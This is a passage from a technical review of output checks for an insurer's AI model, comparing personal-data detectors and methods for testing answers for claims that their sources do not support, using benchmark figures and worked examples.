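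| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

The most sensitive group covers religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, crime, health, allergies and dates of birth. Presidio found 7% of these items and 23% of those in the least sensitive group, which includes cities and job titles. Its rules have no pattern that matches a sentence such as "the policyholder has diabetes". The other four detectors all did best on the most sensitive group.

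The language models' lead on this group may be smaller in practice. Vats and colleagues point out that a religion or an illness tends to appear in distinctive words in generated text, as in "Religion: Catholic", while in real messages it may only be implied. Privacy Filter's recall of 0.57 also overstates its performance, because much of it came through the broad category for account numbers, and the tool still had difficulty detecting religion.

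REDACT also separates complete items from partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number. Presidio found 23% of the complete items and 2% of the partial ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Another group contains text that is already masked, such as "[NAME]", and strings garbled by scanning errors. The benchmark counts a missed "[NAME]" as an error, but an output check doesn't need to flag a name that is already hidden.

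The labels seem sound. Two annotators checked 510 items and agreed with the benchmark on the type and the span about 99% of the time. Agreement on the sensitivity groups was lower, at 90.5%. Most items fall into an obvious group, so much of that agreement could arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25.

Language models are not always the most accurate detectors. On SPY's medical questions, Uppala measured an F1 of 0.702 for GPT-4o and 0.464 for Privacy Filter, but on PII-Masking-300k Privacy Filter did better, scoring 0.855 to GPT-4o's 0.543. GPT-4o tended to find the personal data but get its exact boundaries wrong. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* that language models also regularly overlook human names in short texts when the context is ambiguous.

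### Changing only the labels

In a study at Cisco, Hsu and Berlin measured how the definitions used to label test data affect detection scores. They had GPT-5 Mini relabel two public test sets, AI4Privacy and Nemotron-PII, under the same definitions as the Cisco detector's training data, then scored the same detector outputs against the old and new labels.

In five AI4Privacy categories (card, driving licence, passport, social security and tax numbers), between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original labels, not the new ones. One of these, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", was originally labelled as containing a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Words that name the category, such as "passport", appeared in 54.2% of the examples that were positive under both sets of labels, but in only 0.24% of those that were positive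 only under the original labels.

The new labels for Nemotron-PII mostly added items. Of the texts labelled as containing an IP address in either version, 29% had that label only in the new one, nearly always because the IP address was part of a web address.

To compare detectors fairly, Hsu and Berlin set the same limit on false alarms for each one. They ran the detectors on 100,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and for each category chose the lowest threshold at which a detector wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of the conversations. The table gives recall on AI4Privacy at those thresholds, first under the new labels and then under the original ones. A dash means the detector has no matching category.

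| Detector | Card number | Telephone number | Social security number | Tax number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco | 0.976 / 0.955 | 0.904 / 0.797 | 0.923 / 0.237 | 0.854 / 0.394 |
| NVIDIA's GLiNER | 0.685 / 0.573 | 0.808 / 0.743 | 0.494 / 0.126 | 0.637 / 0.243 |
| GLiNER2-PII | 0.568 / 0.416 | 0.935 / 0.886 | – | 0.395 / 0.110 |
| Privacy Filter | – | 0.948 / 0.953 | – | – |

The Cisco detector's recall on social security numbers differs by 69 percentage points between the original and new labels, although the texts and the detector's output are identical. Across both test sets, the detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones.

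The new labels are open to question. Hsu and Berlin had two other language models judge a sample of the AI4Privacy examples on which the labels disagreed, and the models chose Cisco's version 68% and 72% of the time. Some of the rejected examples looked genuine, including one with a number in the format of a Swiss social security number, which an informed reader would recognise without explanation. Cisco's labels also determined what counted as a false alarm in the WildChat conversations, which may favour a detector trained on the same definitions.

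The 0.1% allowance for wrongly flagged conversations is strict, and recall improves quickly when an operator relaxes it. Raising the allowance to 0.5% increases GLiNER2-PII's recall on card numbers under the new labels from 0.568 to 0.815, and the Cisco detector's recall on tax numbers from 0.854 to 0.953. The allowance applies to each category separately, so a detector that looks for twelve categories could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations with a 0.1% allowance and up to 6% with a 0.5% allowance.

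### Words that identify a number

The disagreement over "YV9022888" is about whether an item counts as personal data when nothing around it indicates what it is. De Bourcy and colleagues measured how much Privacy Filter depends on cues in the surrounding text. They generated about 1,200 short English examples in each of three forms: with a cue before the item ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), with the cue after it, and with no cue.

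| Recall | Cue before | Cue after | No cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All categories | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |
| Telephone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

Email addresses are recognisable by their form, so the cue hardly matters. The filter misses two in three telephone numbers that appear without a cue, because the digits could be many other things.

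Relying on cue words is a problem for an output check because an assistant's answers are often short. If a customer asks for Lena Vogt's telephone number and the model replies "030 23125 014", the cue "telephone number" is only in the question. A check that covers only the answer has to work from a bare number. Giving the detector the question too would put the cue before the number, where it helps most. The system could then ignore any flags on the question itself.

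A cue also helps less when it is far from the personal data. In another test, "marigold" was defined early in a text as standing for an electricity account number, but the number appeared only after a long stretch of unrelated chat. The filter missed more of these numbers as the distance grew. De Bourcy and colleagues think the filter's training data probably contained too few examples of this kind. Unusual formatting also lowers recall.

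### Conflicting results on languages

Uppala and OpenAI seem to disagree about whether Privacy Filter works on non-Latin scripts. Uppala advises against using it for them, reporting an F1 of 0.038 for Farsi, which uses the Arabic script, and 0.027 for Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic. De Bourcy and colleagues at OpenAI report F1 scores of 0.878 for Arabic and 0.895 for Russian.

The two tests used different languages and very different texts. Uppala's figures come from MultiCoNER, a general test of name recognition, and cover only people's names in encyclopedic text. OpenAI's come from synthetic documents full of telephone numbers, email addresses and other personal details. Italian and Portuguese, which both sides tested, show how much the text matters:

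| Language | F1 on names in encyclopedic text | F1 on synthetic personal data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italian | 0.05 | 0.921 |
| Portuguese | 0.07 | 0.933 |
| English | 0.397 | 0.934 |

Italian and Portuguese both use the Latin alphabet, so the script cannot be the main reason for the near-zero scores. One likely reason is that encyclopedias mostly cover public figures, while Privacy Filter's category covers private people's names. Leaving a famous footballer's name unflagged may therefore be correct, but MultiCoNER counts it as a miss. This would not explain why English scores so much higher than Ukrainian. Uppala suspects that the training data covered some languages much better than others.

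OpenAI's own results also show a smaller gap between languages. When a cue came before the item, the filter's recall was 0.956 in English, 0.793 in Russian and 0.719 in Arabic. (The model card elsewhere gives 0.863, without explanation, for what appear to be the same English examples.) The Cisco detector similarly found all of the English card, social security and tax numbers included in both sets of labels, but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu. An insurer with customers who use several languages needs a separate recall figure for each language.

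### False alarms

Numbers that identify nobody are a common cause of false alarms. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues studied 1,000 real mathematics tutoring sessions in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026). The tutoring platform had already used Presidio to remove personal data. Presidio had removed something from 4,648 messages, and at least one removal was wrong in 3,015 of them (65%). In one message, it apparently mistook the decimals in "9351 / 7 = 1335.8571" for a driving licence number. More than half of the wrong removals were in the passages with the most mathematics, which made up about a third of the text.

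Presidio also missed 159 names. It found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and people often type names in lowercase in chats.

Zhou and colleagues then compared detectors on the sessions. Presidio had a precision of 0.254 and an F1 of 0.379. A language model that received instructions about mathematics, with the number-heavy passages marked, had an F1 of 0.821. A language model also produced most of the reference labels, under human supervision, which may have raised the language-model detectors' scores. Even so, an insurer's answers are full of amounts, dates and policy numbers, and a rule-based detector could easily make the same mistakes on them. In Sadani and Kumar's forms, dates alone caused 44.5% of Privacy Filter's false alarms.

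Language models also raise false alarms. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (Danish, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) collected links from public websites that display text messages sent to shared phone numbers. A language model searched the linked pages for personal data, and experts reviewed the 1,916 pages it flagged. They confirmed 553, or 29%. That precision was acceptable in the study because only confirmed pages were counted. With the same precision, an output check that blocked answers on the model's flags alone would be wrong about seven times in ten.

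### Tests on real answers

Most of these figures come from synthetic documents because, as Zaratiana and colleagues explain, the most realistic examples of personal data are also the most sensitive and the hardest to share. Language models wrote many of the synthetic documents, so their style may be fairly close to that of a model's answers. Their content differs more, since a REDACT record contains 24 labelled items on average, while most of an insurer's answers should contain none.

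Each test on real text covers only part of the problem. People wrote the tutoring transcripts, with typing errors and missing capitals that a model's answers rarely have. WildChat contains real conversations with a model, but Hsu and Berlin used it only to set the false alarm rate and measured recall on the two synthetic sets. They also cite PII-TRACE, a 2026 benchmark of conversations with language models, for the finding that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag far too much ordinary text. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) comes closest to an output check because it compares four detectors on personal data in text that models generated.

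An insurer can run its own test of a detector without exposing anybody's data by filling a copy of its records with invented customers, putting questions to the assistant and searching the answers for the invented names and numbers. Because the insurer knows every detail in those records, it can count the disclosures the detector missed as well as those it caught. A plain search would overlook details the model reworded, so somebody would still have to read a sample of the answers.

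## How an answer is tested for unsupported claims

A support check usually compares an answer with its sources one claim at a time. It splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, selects the relevant source passages, checks whether they support the claim, and combines the verdicts. Each step uses the previous step's output, so a mistake in splitting the answer can lead to a wrong verdict on the whole answer.

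Two papers from 2023 set this pattern. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) had language models write short biographies, split these into "atomic facts" (short statements that each contain one piece of information), and counted the share that Wikipedia supported. *Ragas* (Es, James et al., 2023) did much the same for RAG answers, but checked them against the retrieved passages instead of Wikipedia. Both methods grade systems during testing, while an output check runs the same steps on a single answer as the customer waits.

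### Splitting the answer into claims

A sentence is often too large to judge as a unit. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, the average sentence contained 4.4 facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gives the example "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", which makes three claims that could each get a different verdict. A checker that treats such a sentence as one claim may pass the whole sentence because the sources support one part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error in its own system.

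Sentence (c) in the insurer's answer makes two claims, one about the date of Vogt's report and one about her telephone number. A language model usually splits sentences into claims. Ragas instructs it to write one or more statements from each sentence. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a checker for RAG answers, adds two rules. The splitter must keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", because "burst pipes may be covered" and "burst pipes are covered" need different evidence. It also receives only the answer, so that the sources can't influence how it words the claims.

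Some text makes no checkable claim, such as "I hope this helps" or a hypothetical example. According to *DecMetrics* (2025), treating such text as claims can penalise an answer unfairly. Claimify, a tool that splits answers into claims, therefore starts by removing anything that can't be verified. Metropolitansky and Larson developed it at Microsoft and describe it in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025).

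A splitter can leave out a claim, so the judge never checks it, or produce one that the answer does not make. Metropolitansky and Larson measured both errors for four splitters, all using GPT-4o, on answers from Microsoft Copilot. One of the four, SAFE, adds instructions to FActScore's original splitting prompt.

| Splitter | Checkable information covered | Claims that follow from the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
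| Claimify | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 96.6% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 99.2% |

VeriScore seldom distorted the text, but a check that used it would miss 44% of the checkable information. DnD covered the most information, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text, so a checker that used it could flag an answer for a statement the answer does not contain.

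Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be reduced, step by step, to "California exists". Sentence (a) could likewise become three claims: the policy covers burst pipes, the cover has a limit, and the limit is 5,000 euros. FActScore used a fixed prompt for splitting. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) instead adjusts the splitting to the text, because a fixed prompt works poorly when sentences contain different amounts of information. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets formal limits on splitting to avoid dividing claims too finely.

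Researchers disagree about whether splitting claims is worthwhile. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small trained checker, found that splitting claims did not consistently improve accuracy and made the checker two to four times as expensive to run. *FaithLens* (2025), a later trained checker, reports the same increase. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made the checking of numerical claims less accurate, mainly because some sub-questions led the model away from the central fact.

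Yu and colleagues gained more from splitting answers. They compared their full method, which checks the answer passage by passage, with a single prompt that asked directly for the unsupported text. The full method raised F1 for whole answers only from 0.727 to 0.776, but it raised F1 for locating the unsupported text from 0.081 to 0.404. So splitting may add little if the system will block or pass the whole answer, but it matters much more if the insurer wants to delete sentence (b) and keep sentence (a).

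### Rewriting each claim to stand alone

"You have 60 days to file" leaves out who must file and what they must file. A rewriting step adds the missing context from the question and the rest of the answer to produce "A customer has 60 days to file a claim for a burst pipe." In sentence (c), the rewriter has to replace "the same problem" with "a burst pipe" and "her" with "Lena Vogt's". If it replaced "the same problem" with "a missed deadline" instead, the judge would correctly find no support for the rewritten claim, and the check would flag the original sentence even though it repeats its source accurately.

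A claim can also look complete but lack important context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulation. If the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker might find that he opposes regulating healthcare and call the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context matters only when it changes the verdict. To test this, they wrote a second version of each claim with all its context restored and checked both versions against evidence from the web. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine.

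An output check searches fewer documents, but the same thing can happen. If the insurer's search returns the terms of a household policy and a business policy, the check could find support for the claim "the limit is 5,000 euros" in the wrong one.

When context doesn't settle the meaning of a sentence, such as "They will update the policy next year", Claimify assesses whether a group of readers would probably agree on an interpretation. If they wouldn't, it excludes the entire sentence, including any clear parts. That is reasonable for a tool that collects claims for fact-checking, but in an output check, an excluded sentence would reach the customer unexamined unless the system counts it as a failure.

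After splitting and rewriting, the insurer's four sentences become five claims:

| Claim | Relevant source text | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) The policy covers burst pipes up to 5,000 euros | Source 1, same limit | Supported |
| (b) A customer has 60 days to file a claim for a burst pipe | Source 1, 30 days | Contradicted |
| (c1) Lena Vogt reported a burst pipe on 3 March | Source 2, same date | Supported |
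| (c2) Lena Vogt's number is 030 23125 014 | Source 2, same number | Supported |
| (d) The policy excludes pipes over 20 years old | None | Not mentioned |

### Contradicted claims and unmentioned claims

Claim (b) fails because it contradicts the 30-day deadline given in Source 1. Claim (d) fails because Source 1 contains nothing about the age of pipes, so the claim could be true or false. Yu and colleagues call these cases "contradicted" and "baseless", and they require their checker to return the conflicting passage for a contradicted claim and no passage for a baseless one.

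An employee can confirm a contradiction by reading one passage. To confirm that the sources do not mention something, a checker has to go through all of them, and even then the exclusion might appear in a document that the search failed to retrieve. A flag on (d) can therefore mean either that the search missed a document or that the model invented the exclusion.

A source can support a claim without stating it word for word. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) defines support for the steps of a model's reasoning to include valid deductions, such as combining facts from two passages or applying a stated rule. For example, if a customer's pipe burst on 1 March, "you must file by 31 March" follows from the 30-day rule, although neither date appears in Source 1.

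Checkers also differ in how they treat claims that the sources don't mention. DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, the documentation for a metric in a widely used testing library, defines a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the sources, so (d) passes. But the same page also describes a true statement missing from the sources as unfaithful, which is a stricter rule. An optional setting, off by default, stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful.

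Under the lenient definition, an answer can score well without any sources. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) used DeepEval to score answers to 250 medical questions for faithfulness. Answers written from retrieved passages scored about 0.90, while answers written without passages scored 0.978. Bal and Puhan explain that the second score is high by construction, because there were no passages for the answers to contradict. An insurer that used this metric to check its answers would therefore get its highest scores when its search returned no passages.

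A lenient rule, which allows some claims from outside the supplied text, suits some tasks. The judge instructions in *Play Favorites* (2025) say to penalize an answer for going beyond that text only if the task requires the answer to come from it, as a summary does. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* separates correct outside knowledge from fabrication, which makes sense for questions about cities because a model may supply useful facts that its briefing omits. A lenient rule does not suit questions about insurance terms, because only the policy determines what it excludes.

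### Why checkers read short passages before the whole source

The judge needs the right evidence for each claim. If the selection step gives it only Source 2 for claim (a), it will find no support for a good claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) points out that no later step can repair this, because a verifier can reject or rescue the evidence it receives but cannot add evidence that the selection step left out.

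Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, measured how selection errors and judging errors combine. They split Twitter rumours into sub-claims. Annotators marked the evidence for each sub-claim in news articles and labelled the sub-claim true, false or unverified. A language model then judged each rumour as a whole.

| What the model received with the rumour | F1 |
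| --- | --- |
| The articles, with no sub-claims | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence and the correct label | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence and a label predicted by a model | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims, each with all the articles and a label predicted by a model | 0.434 |

Wrong labels did modest damage when each sub-claim was paired with its matching evidence. When every sub-claim came with the same set of articles, the result was much worse than without splitting the claim. The kind of wrong label also seemed to matter. A second, much less accurate labelling model led to nearly the same final F1 (0.584 with matched evidence), which Akhter and colleagues attribute to its tendency to output "unverified" in uncertain cases. However, it recognised only 4% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31% for the better model.

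RT4CHART handles selection by reading the whole source twice. It first cuts the source into passages of 25 sentences, each sharing ten sentences with the next, and a judge model compares every claim with every passage. Yu and colleagues chose short passages because a judge that reads a long source all at once may miss a subtle contradiction. The checker then merges the verdicts for each claim. The provisional verdict is "contradicted" if any passage contradicts the claim, "supported" if none contradicts it and at least one supports it, and "not mentioned" otherwise.

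Short passages have the opposite weakness, because the evidence for a claim may be spread over several of them. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a subscription policy has four sentences:

1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension.
2. Only new users qualify, and they must first verify their identity.
3. The trial lasts 14 days.
4. Users who qualify may request one extension of seven days.

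One claim in the answer is that verified new users can extend the free trial once by seven days. This follows from sentences 1, 2 and 4 of the policy together. No two-sentence passage contains all three, so the provisional verdict is "not mentioned". The judge then reads the whole policy, combines the three sentences and changes the verdict to "supported".

The second reading can also overturn a verdict of "contradicted". Suppose the insurer's general terms give 30 days for filing and a later clause extends this to 60 days for water damage. The passage with the general rule contradicts claim (b), but the policy as a whole supports it. When a claim's provisional verdict is "supported" or "contradicted", the judge receives the passage that led to that verdict as a hint, but it still has to find its final evidence in the full source.

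Checking this thoroughly requires many verdicts. A source of 100 sentences makes six passages, so five claims need 30 provisional verdicts and five final ones. The second reading raised recall from 65.5% to 71.8% on one test set but left F1 unchanged on another. Some checkers omit this step. The version of Ragas in *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) compares each statement with the documents one at a time, because the model can take only a limited amount of text, so it would tend to miss a claim that rests on two documents together.

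### Four ways to judge a claim against a passage

The simplest method matches numbers and strings. A program extracts the figures, dates and names from each claim and searches for them in the sources. It would find "5,000", "3 March" and Vogt's telephone number, but not "60" or "20". On this answer it gets all five claims right with very little computation, if it ignores the "1" in "(Source 1)".

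Matching only checks that a figure occurs somewhere in the source, so a claim that misuses the figure can pass. "The policy covers burst pipes only above 5,000 euros" would pass, as would an answer that presents the bank's late-payment fee as a transaction charge. The correct deduction "you must file by 31 March" would fail because the source doesn't state that date. Matching is therefore most useful as an extra test for figures, alongside a method that takes meaning into account.

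An entailment classifier is a model trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Here it compares a claim with a source passage. Given the passage "claims must be filed within 30 days" and claim (b), it should assign most of the probability to contradiction. Given Source 1 and claim (d), it should rate "neither" as most likely.

These classifiers often work best on short texts. One of the checkers tested in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) therefore splits the source into five chunks and uses the chunk that best supports the sentence. Newer trained checkers can take longer documents, but many return only a support score. Vectara's commercial model, for example, gives a whole answer one consistency score. A single score can't show whether the source contradicts a claim or doesn't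 mention it.

A tagger marks the unsupported words directly. Like Privacy Filter, it labels every token of the answer, but it also receives the sources and labels each token by whether they support it. LettuceDetect is one such model. It doesn't split or rewrite the answer, so it avoids the errors of those steps. In sentence (b), it could mark just "60 days". Yu and colleagues note that it doesn't return the evidence behind its marks. An employee reviewing the flag would have to find the 30-day rule in the policy without help.

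The fourth method gives the claim and the source to a judge model. In Ragas, the judge receives all the statements in one prompt and returns a short explanation for each, followed by a yes or no. Later systems require more detailed output. In RT4CHART, for example, the judge chooses one of three verdicts and returns the evidence for its choice. A judge model can handle paraphrases and deductions without special training, and an operator can change the definition of support by rewriting the instructions.

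A model can explain its verdict on a claim and still be wrong. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) trained a small language model to reason about claims before judging them, then sorted its mistakes by type. The model accepted some claims because they shared words with the source. In other cases it failed to combine information from several sentences, confused negations or times, or required explicit evidence for every detail. It also produced confident justifications with no basis in the document, and on mathematical claims it sometimes interpreted the problem correctly but miscalculated. Any of these errors could affect an insurer, whose documents are full of deadlines, exceptions and amounts.

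### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it. Removing a source should lower the probability of a sentence that depends on it, but hardly change the probability of one the model would have written anyway. Researchers had used this change in probability to score whole summaries and answers before Bouke applied it to single sentences.

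The method takes the finished answer and has a model score it twice without generating anything new. For a sentence *y* of *n* tokens, the gap is

gap(*y*) = (1/*n*) × Σₜ [log p(yₜ | bₜ, *c*) − log p(yₜ | bₜ, ∅)].

Here yₜ is token number *t*, bₜ is the answer text before that token, *c* is the source material and ∅ means the model receives no source. The formula averages the difference between each token's two log probabilities over the sentence. The check flags sentences whose average difference falls below a threshold.

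The next table applies it to a few tokens from three of the insurer's sentences, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Sentence | Token | With source | Without source | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | covered | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| (a) | 5,000 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| (a) | euros | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| (b) | 60 | 0.02 | 0.20 | −2.30 |
| (b) | days | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
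| (d) | 20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| (d) | years | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| (d) | excluded | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.10 |

The averages are 1.87 for (a), −1.12 for (b) and 0.04 for (d), so a threshold of 0.5 would flag (b) and (d). The gap for (b) is negative because a source that gives 30 days makes "60" less likely. Real contradictions don't always show up so clearly, and Bouke leaves separating them from unmentioned claims to future work.

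To find the passage a sentence depends on, the method removes one chunk of the source at a time and scores the answer again. The chunk whose removal most lowers the sentence's probability may be the passage that supports it. With *K* chunks, this takes *K* + 2 scoring runs in total, while measuring the gap alone takes two.

The gap's main advantage is that it takes little computation. The scoring model can be small and does not have to be the one that wrote the answer. With a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, calculating the gap took about one forty-seventh of the computation that a judge model needed, though the gap was less accurate.

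The gap measures how much a sentence's probability depends on the source, which can differ from how well the source supports it. A source about burst pipes could make any sentence about pipes more probable, including the invented exclusion in (d). A supported sentence may have a small gap if the model could have predicted it from memory. This happens often with short factual answers, where Bouke found the method weakest. Removing chunks one by one is also less informative when two chunks contain the same fact, because taking away either one changes little.

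### Combining the verdicts

The most common summary is the share of claims that the sources support:

support share = number of supported claims ÷ number of claims.

This share is the Ragas faithfulness score, which the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists as a metric. FActScore averages the same share over all the answers a model gives. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, uses the same formula.

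If the insurer judges whole sentences, (a) and (c) are supported, so the share is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Splitting (c) makes it 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Splitting (a) into three as well would make it 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. The customer would read the same answer each time. A threshold on this score is therefore meaningful for only one way of splitting, and an operator who changes the splitter has to set a new threshold.

Min and colleagues state that their version of the formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether a source supports a given fact, that every fact is equally important, and that the sources do not conflict. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, but answers checked against an insurer's documents often won't. A customer can lose the whole claim because of a wrong deadline, while a wrong date for somebody else's burst pipe does the customer no harm. A search may also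 return last year's policy together with this year's. The share also ignores omissions, so an answer consisting only of sentence (a) would score 100% without telling the customer about the deadline.

The stricter alternative flags the answer if any claim fails:

flag = 1 if at least one claim is contradicted or not mentioned, and 0 otherwise.

RT4CHART uses this rule and labels the whole answer "contradicted" if any claim is contradicted, as (b) is here. *MiniCheck* applied the same logic to individual sentences in its splitting experiment, counting a sentence as supported only if all its parts were. The rule catches a single invented exclusion among 19 correct claims, which would be hidden by reporting only that 95% of the claims are supported.

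Flagging an answer when any of its claims is rejected makes the result sensitive to every mistake in the earlier steps. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and these errors are independent, it will flag 23% of fully supported answers with five claims and 64% of those with twenty.

Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a score that treats contradicted and unmentioned claims separately. Without its weights for different types of evidence and its extra category for alternative explanations, the formula is

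S = G ÷ (G + U + ρX),

where G, U and X are the numbers of supported, unmentioned and contradicted claims, and ρ is a penalty between 0 and 1. The insurer's answer has G = 3, U = 1 and X = 1. If ρ is 1, the score is 0.60. If ρ is 0, contradicted claims drop out of the calculation and the score rises to 0.75, which is the inflation that Kamelhar wants to prevent. But since ρ cannot exceed 1, a contradicted claim never lowers the score by more than an unmentioned one with the same weight. An insurer that considers the wrong deadline worse than the invented exclusion would need a different formula or a separate rule for contradictions.

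### Answers written without sources

Sometimes a checker has no documents to compare the answer with, because the search returned none or the assistant answered a general question without searching. The checker can then look for evidence itself, ask the model the same question again or examine the model's internal signals.

Searching for evidence is the method closest to an ordinary support check. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's set-ups, a language model wrote five successive search queries for each claim, and the top three Google results for each query became the evidence. A claim with no search results counted as unsupported. The verdict depends on the wording of the queries and the quality of the pages, because it shows whether the claim agrees with what the search engine found. A web search for the insurer's deadline could easily find another company's terms.

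Repeated sampling tests an answer without comparing it to documents. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, rests on the idea that a model's answers to the same question tend to agree when it has learned a fact and differ when it hasn't. Yu and colleagues ran a version that generates ten more answers and checks whether each one supports the original. An answer that supports it scores 0, one that doesn't scores 1, and an unclear result scores 0.5. If seven answers support the original, two don't and one is unclear, the average is 0.25, which is below their threshold of 0.5, so the original answer passes.

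*IUQ* (2026) tests individual claims in long answers. The model answers questions about each claim without the original text in its input, and the method estimates how much these answers contradict that claim and earlier ones. Removing the original text matters because the model may otherwise stay consistent with a detail it invented earlier.

Both methods measure consistency. If many insurers allow 60 days and the model learned that figure in training, it may write "60 days" ten times out of ten, and the check would pass the claim even if it is unsupported. Generating the extra answers also takes far more compute than scoring an existing one.

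Internal signals include token probabilities, the model's uncertainty over possible answers with different meanings, and patterns in its hidden layers. Es and colleagues describe a 2023 method that trains a classifier on one hidden layer to predict whether a statement is true. Such signals mostly measure the model's confidence, which Bouke considers a weak guide to support because an unsupported sentence can be as fluent as a supported one. An insurer that uses another company's model over the internet also has no access to its hidden layers, and some providers do not release token probabilities either.

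## How accurate unsupported-claim checks are

Researchers test support checks on answers in which people have already marked the unsupported claims. Most of the results below come from two collections of these answers, RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact, or from relabelled versions of them. The best checks tested in 2026 find most of the answers with unsupported claims, but they also flag many answers without any. The human labels are also less reliable than they first appear.

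### What people labelled

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave each of six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, the same 2,965 tasks and collected 17,790 answers. In each task, the model answered an everyday question using three retrieved passages, summarised a news article, or described a restaurant or bar using structured records and customer reviews.

Paid annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related subject marked every span that contradicted the source or added to it. An addition counted as an error even if it was probably true, which is the strict rule an insurer needs. Two annotators labelled each answer independently. They agreed on 91.8% of answers but only 78.8% of spans. A third review settled the larger differences.

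At least one marked span appeared in 43.1% of the answers, including 68.6% of the descriptions and 29.1% of the answers to questions. The rate also varied widely by model. Marked errors appeared in 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers to questions and in 510 of the smallest Llama 2 model's. Additions were much more common than contradictions.

LLM-AggreFact, a test introduced in *MiniCheck*, combines ten existing datasets. Each item consists of a document, a claim of about one sentence and a human label of supported or unsupported. The documents include news, interviews, Wikipedia paragraphs and web pages. Language models wrote most of the claims, and nobody inserted errors on purpose. Contradictions are rare and have no separate label. Different research groups labelled the ten datasets, so no single agreement rate describes them all. In 2024, the small MiniCheck model matched GPT-4's accuracy on this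 test at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

### Errors that the labellers missed

Two annotators can agree and both overlook the same error. When the company Blue Guardrails relabelled 408 of the RAGTruth answers, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled all 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test set and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. They used a language model to judge the answers, and two of the researchers reviewed by hand the 1,546 answers where its results differed from the original labels. The researchers found at least one error in 676 answers that the original annotators had left unmarked.

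A quarter of the 3,540 new spans were numerical or logical mistakes. For example, one source reported that 100 people had fallen ill (95 passengers and five crew members), but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another 18% were inferences that the model had stated as facts.

The new labels are probably more complete, but Yu and colleagues did not review the original labels where the language model agreed with them, except in a spot check of 70 answers that found over 98% correct. They also built one of the detectors they then tested on these labels.

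Missing labels distort a detector's score. If the detector correctly flags "100 passengers" as an error but the annotators missed it, the flag counts as a false alarm. Scores on the original labels therefore can't be compared with scores on the revised labels.

### The area under the curve

Many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. AUC is the probability that a check gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen unsupported item than to a randomly chosen supported one.

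Suppose a check gives two unsupported sentences scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported sentences scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. An unsupported sentence can be paired with a supported one in six ways, and the unsupported sentence scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the unsupported sentence scores higher, which here is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

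The AUC does not depend on a threshold or on how common errors are, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. For the same reason, an operator cannot use it to work out how many good answers a check would block.

### Seven ways to check a sentence

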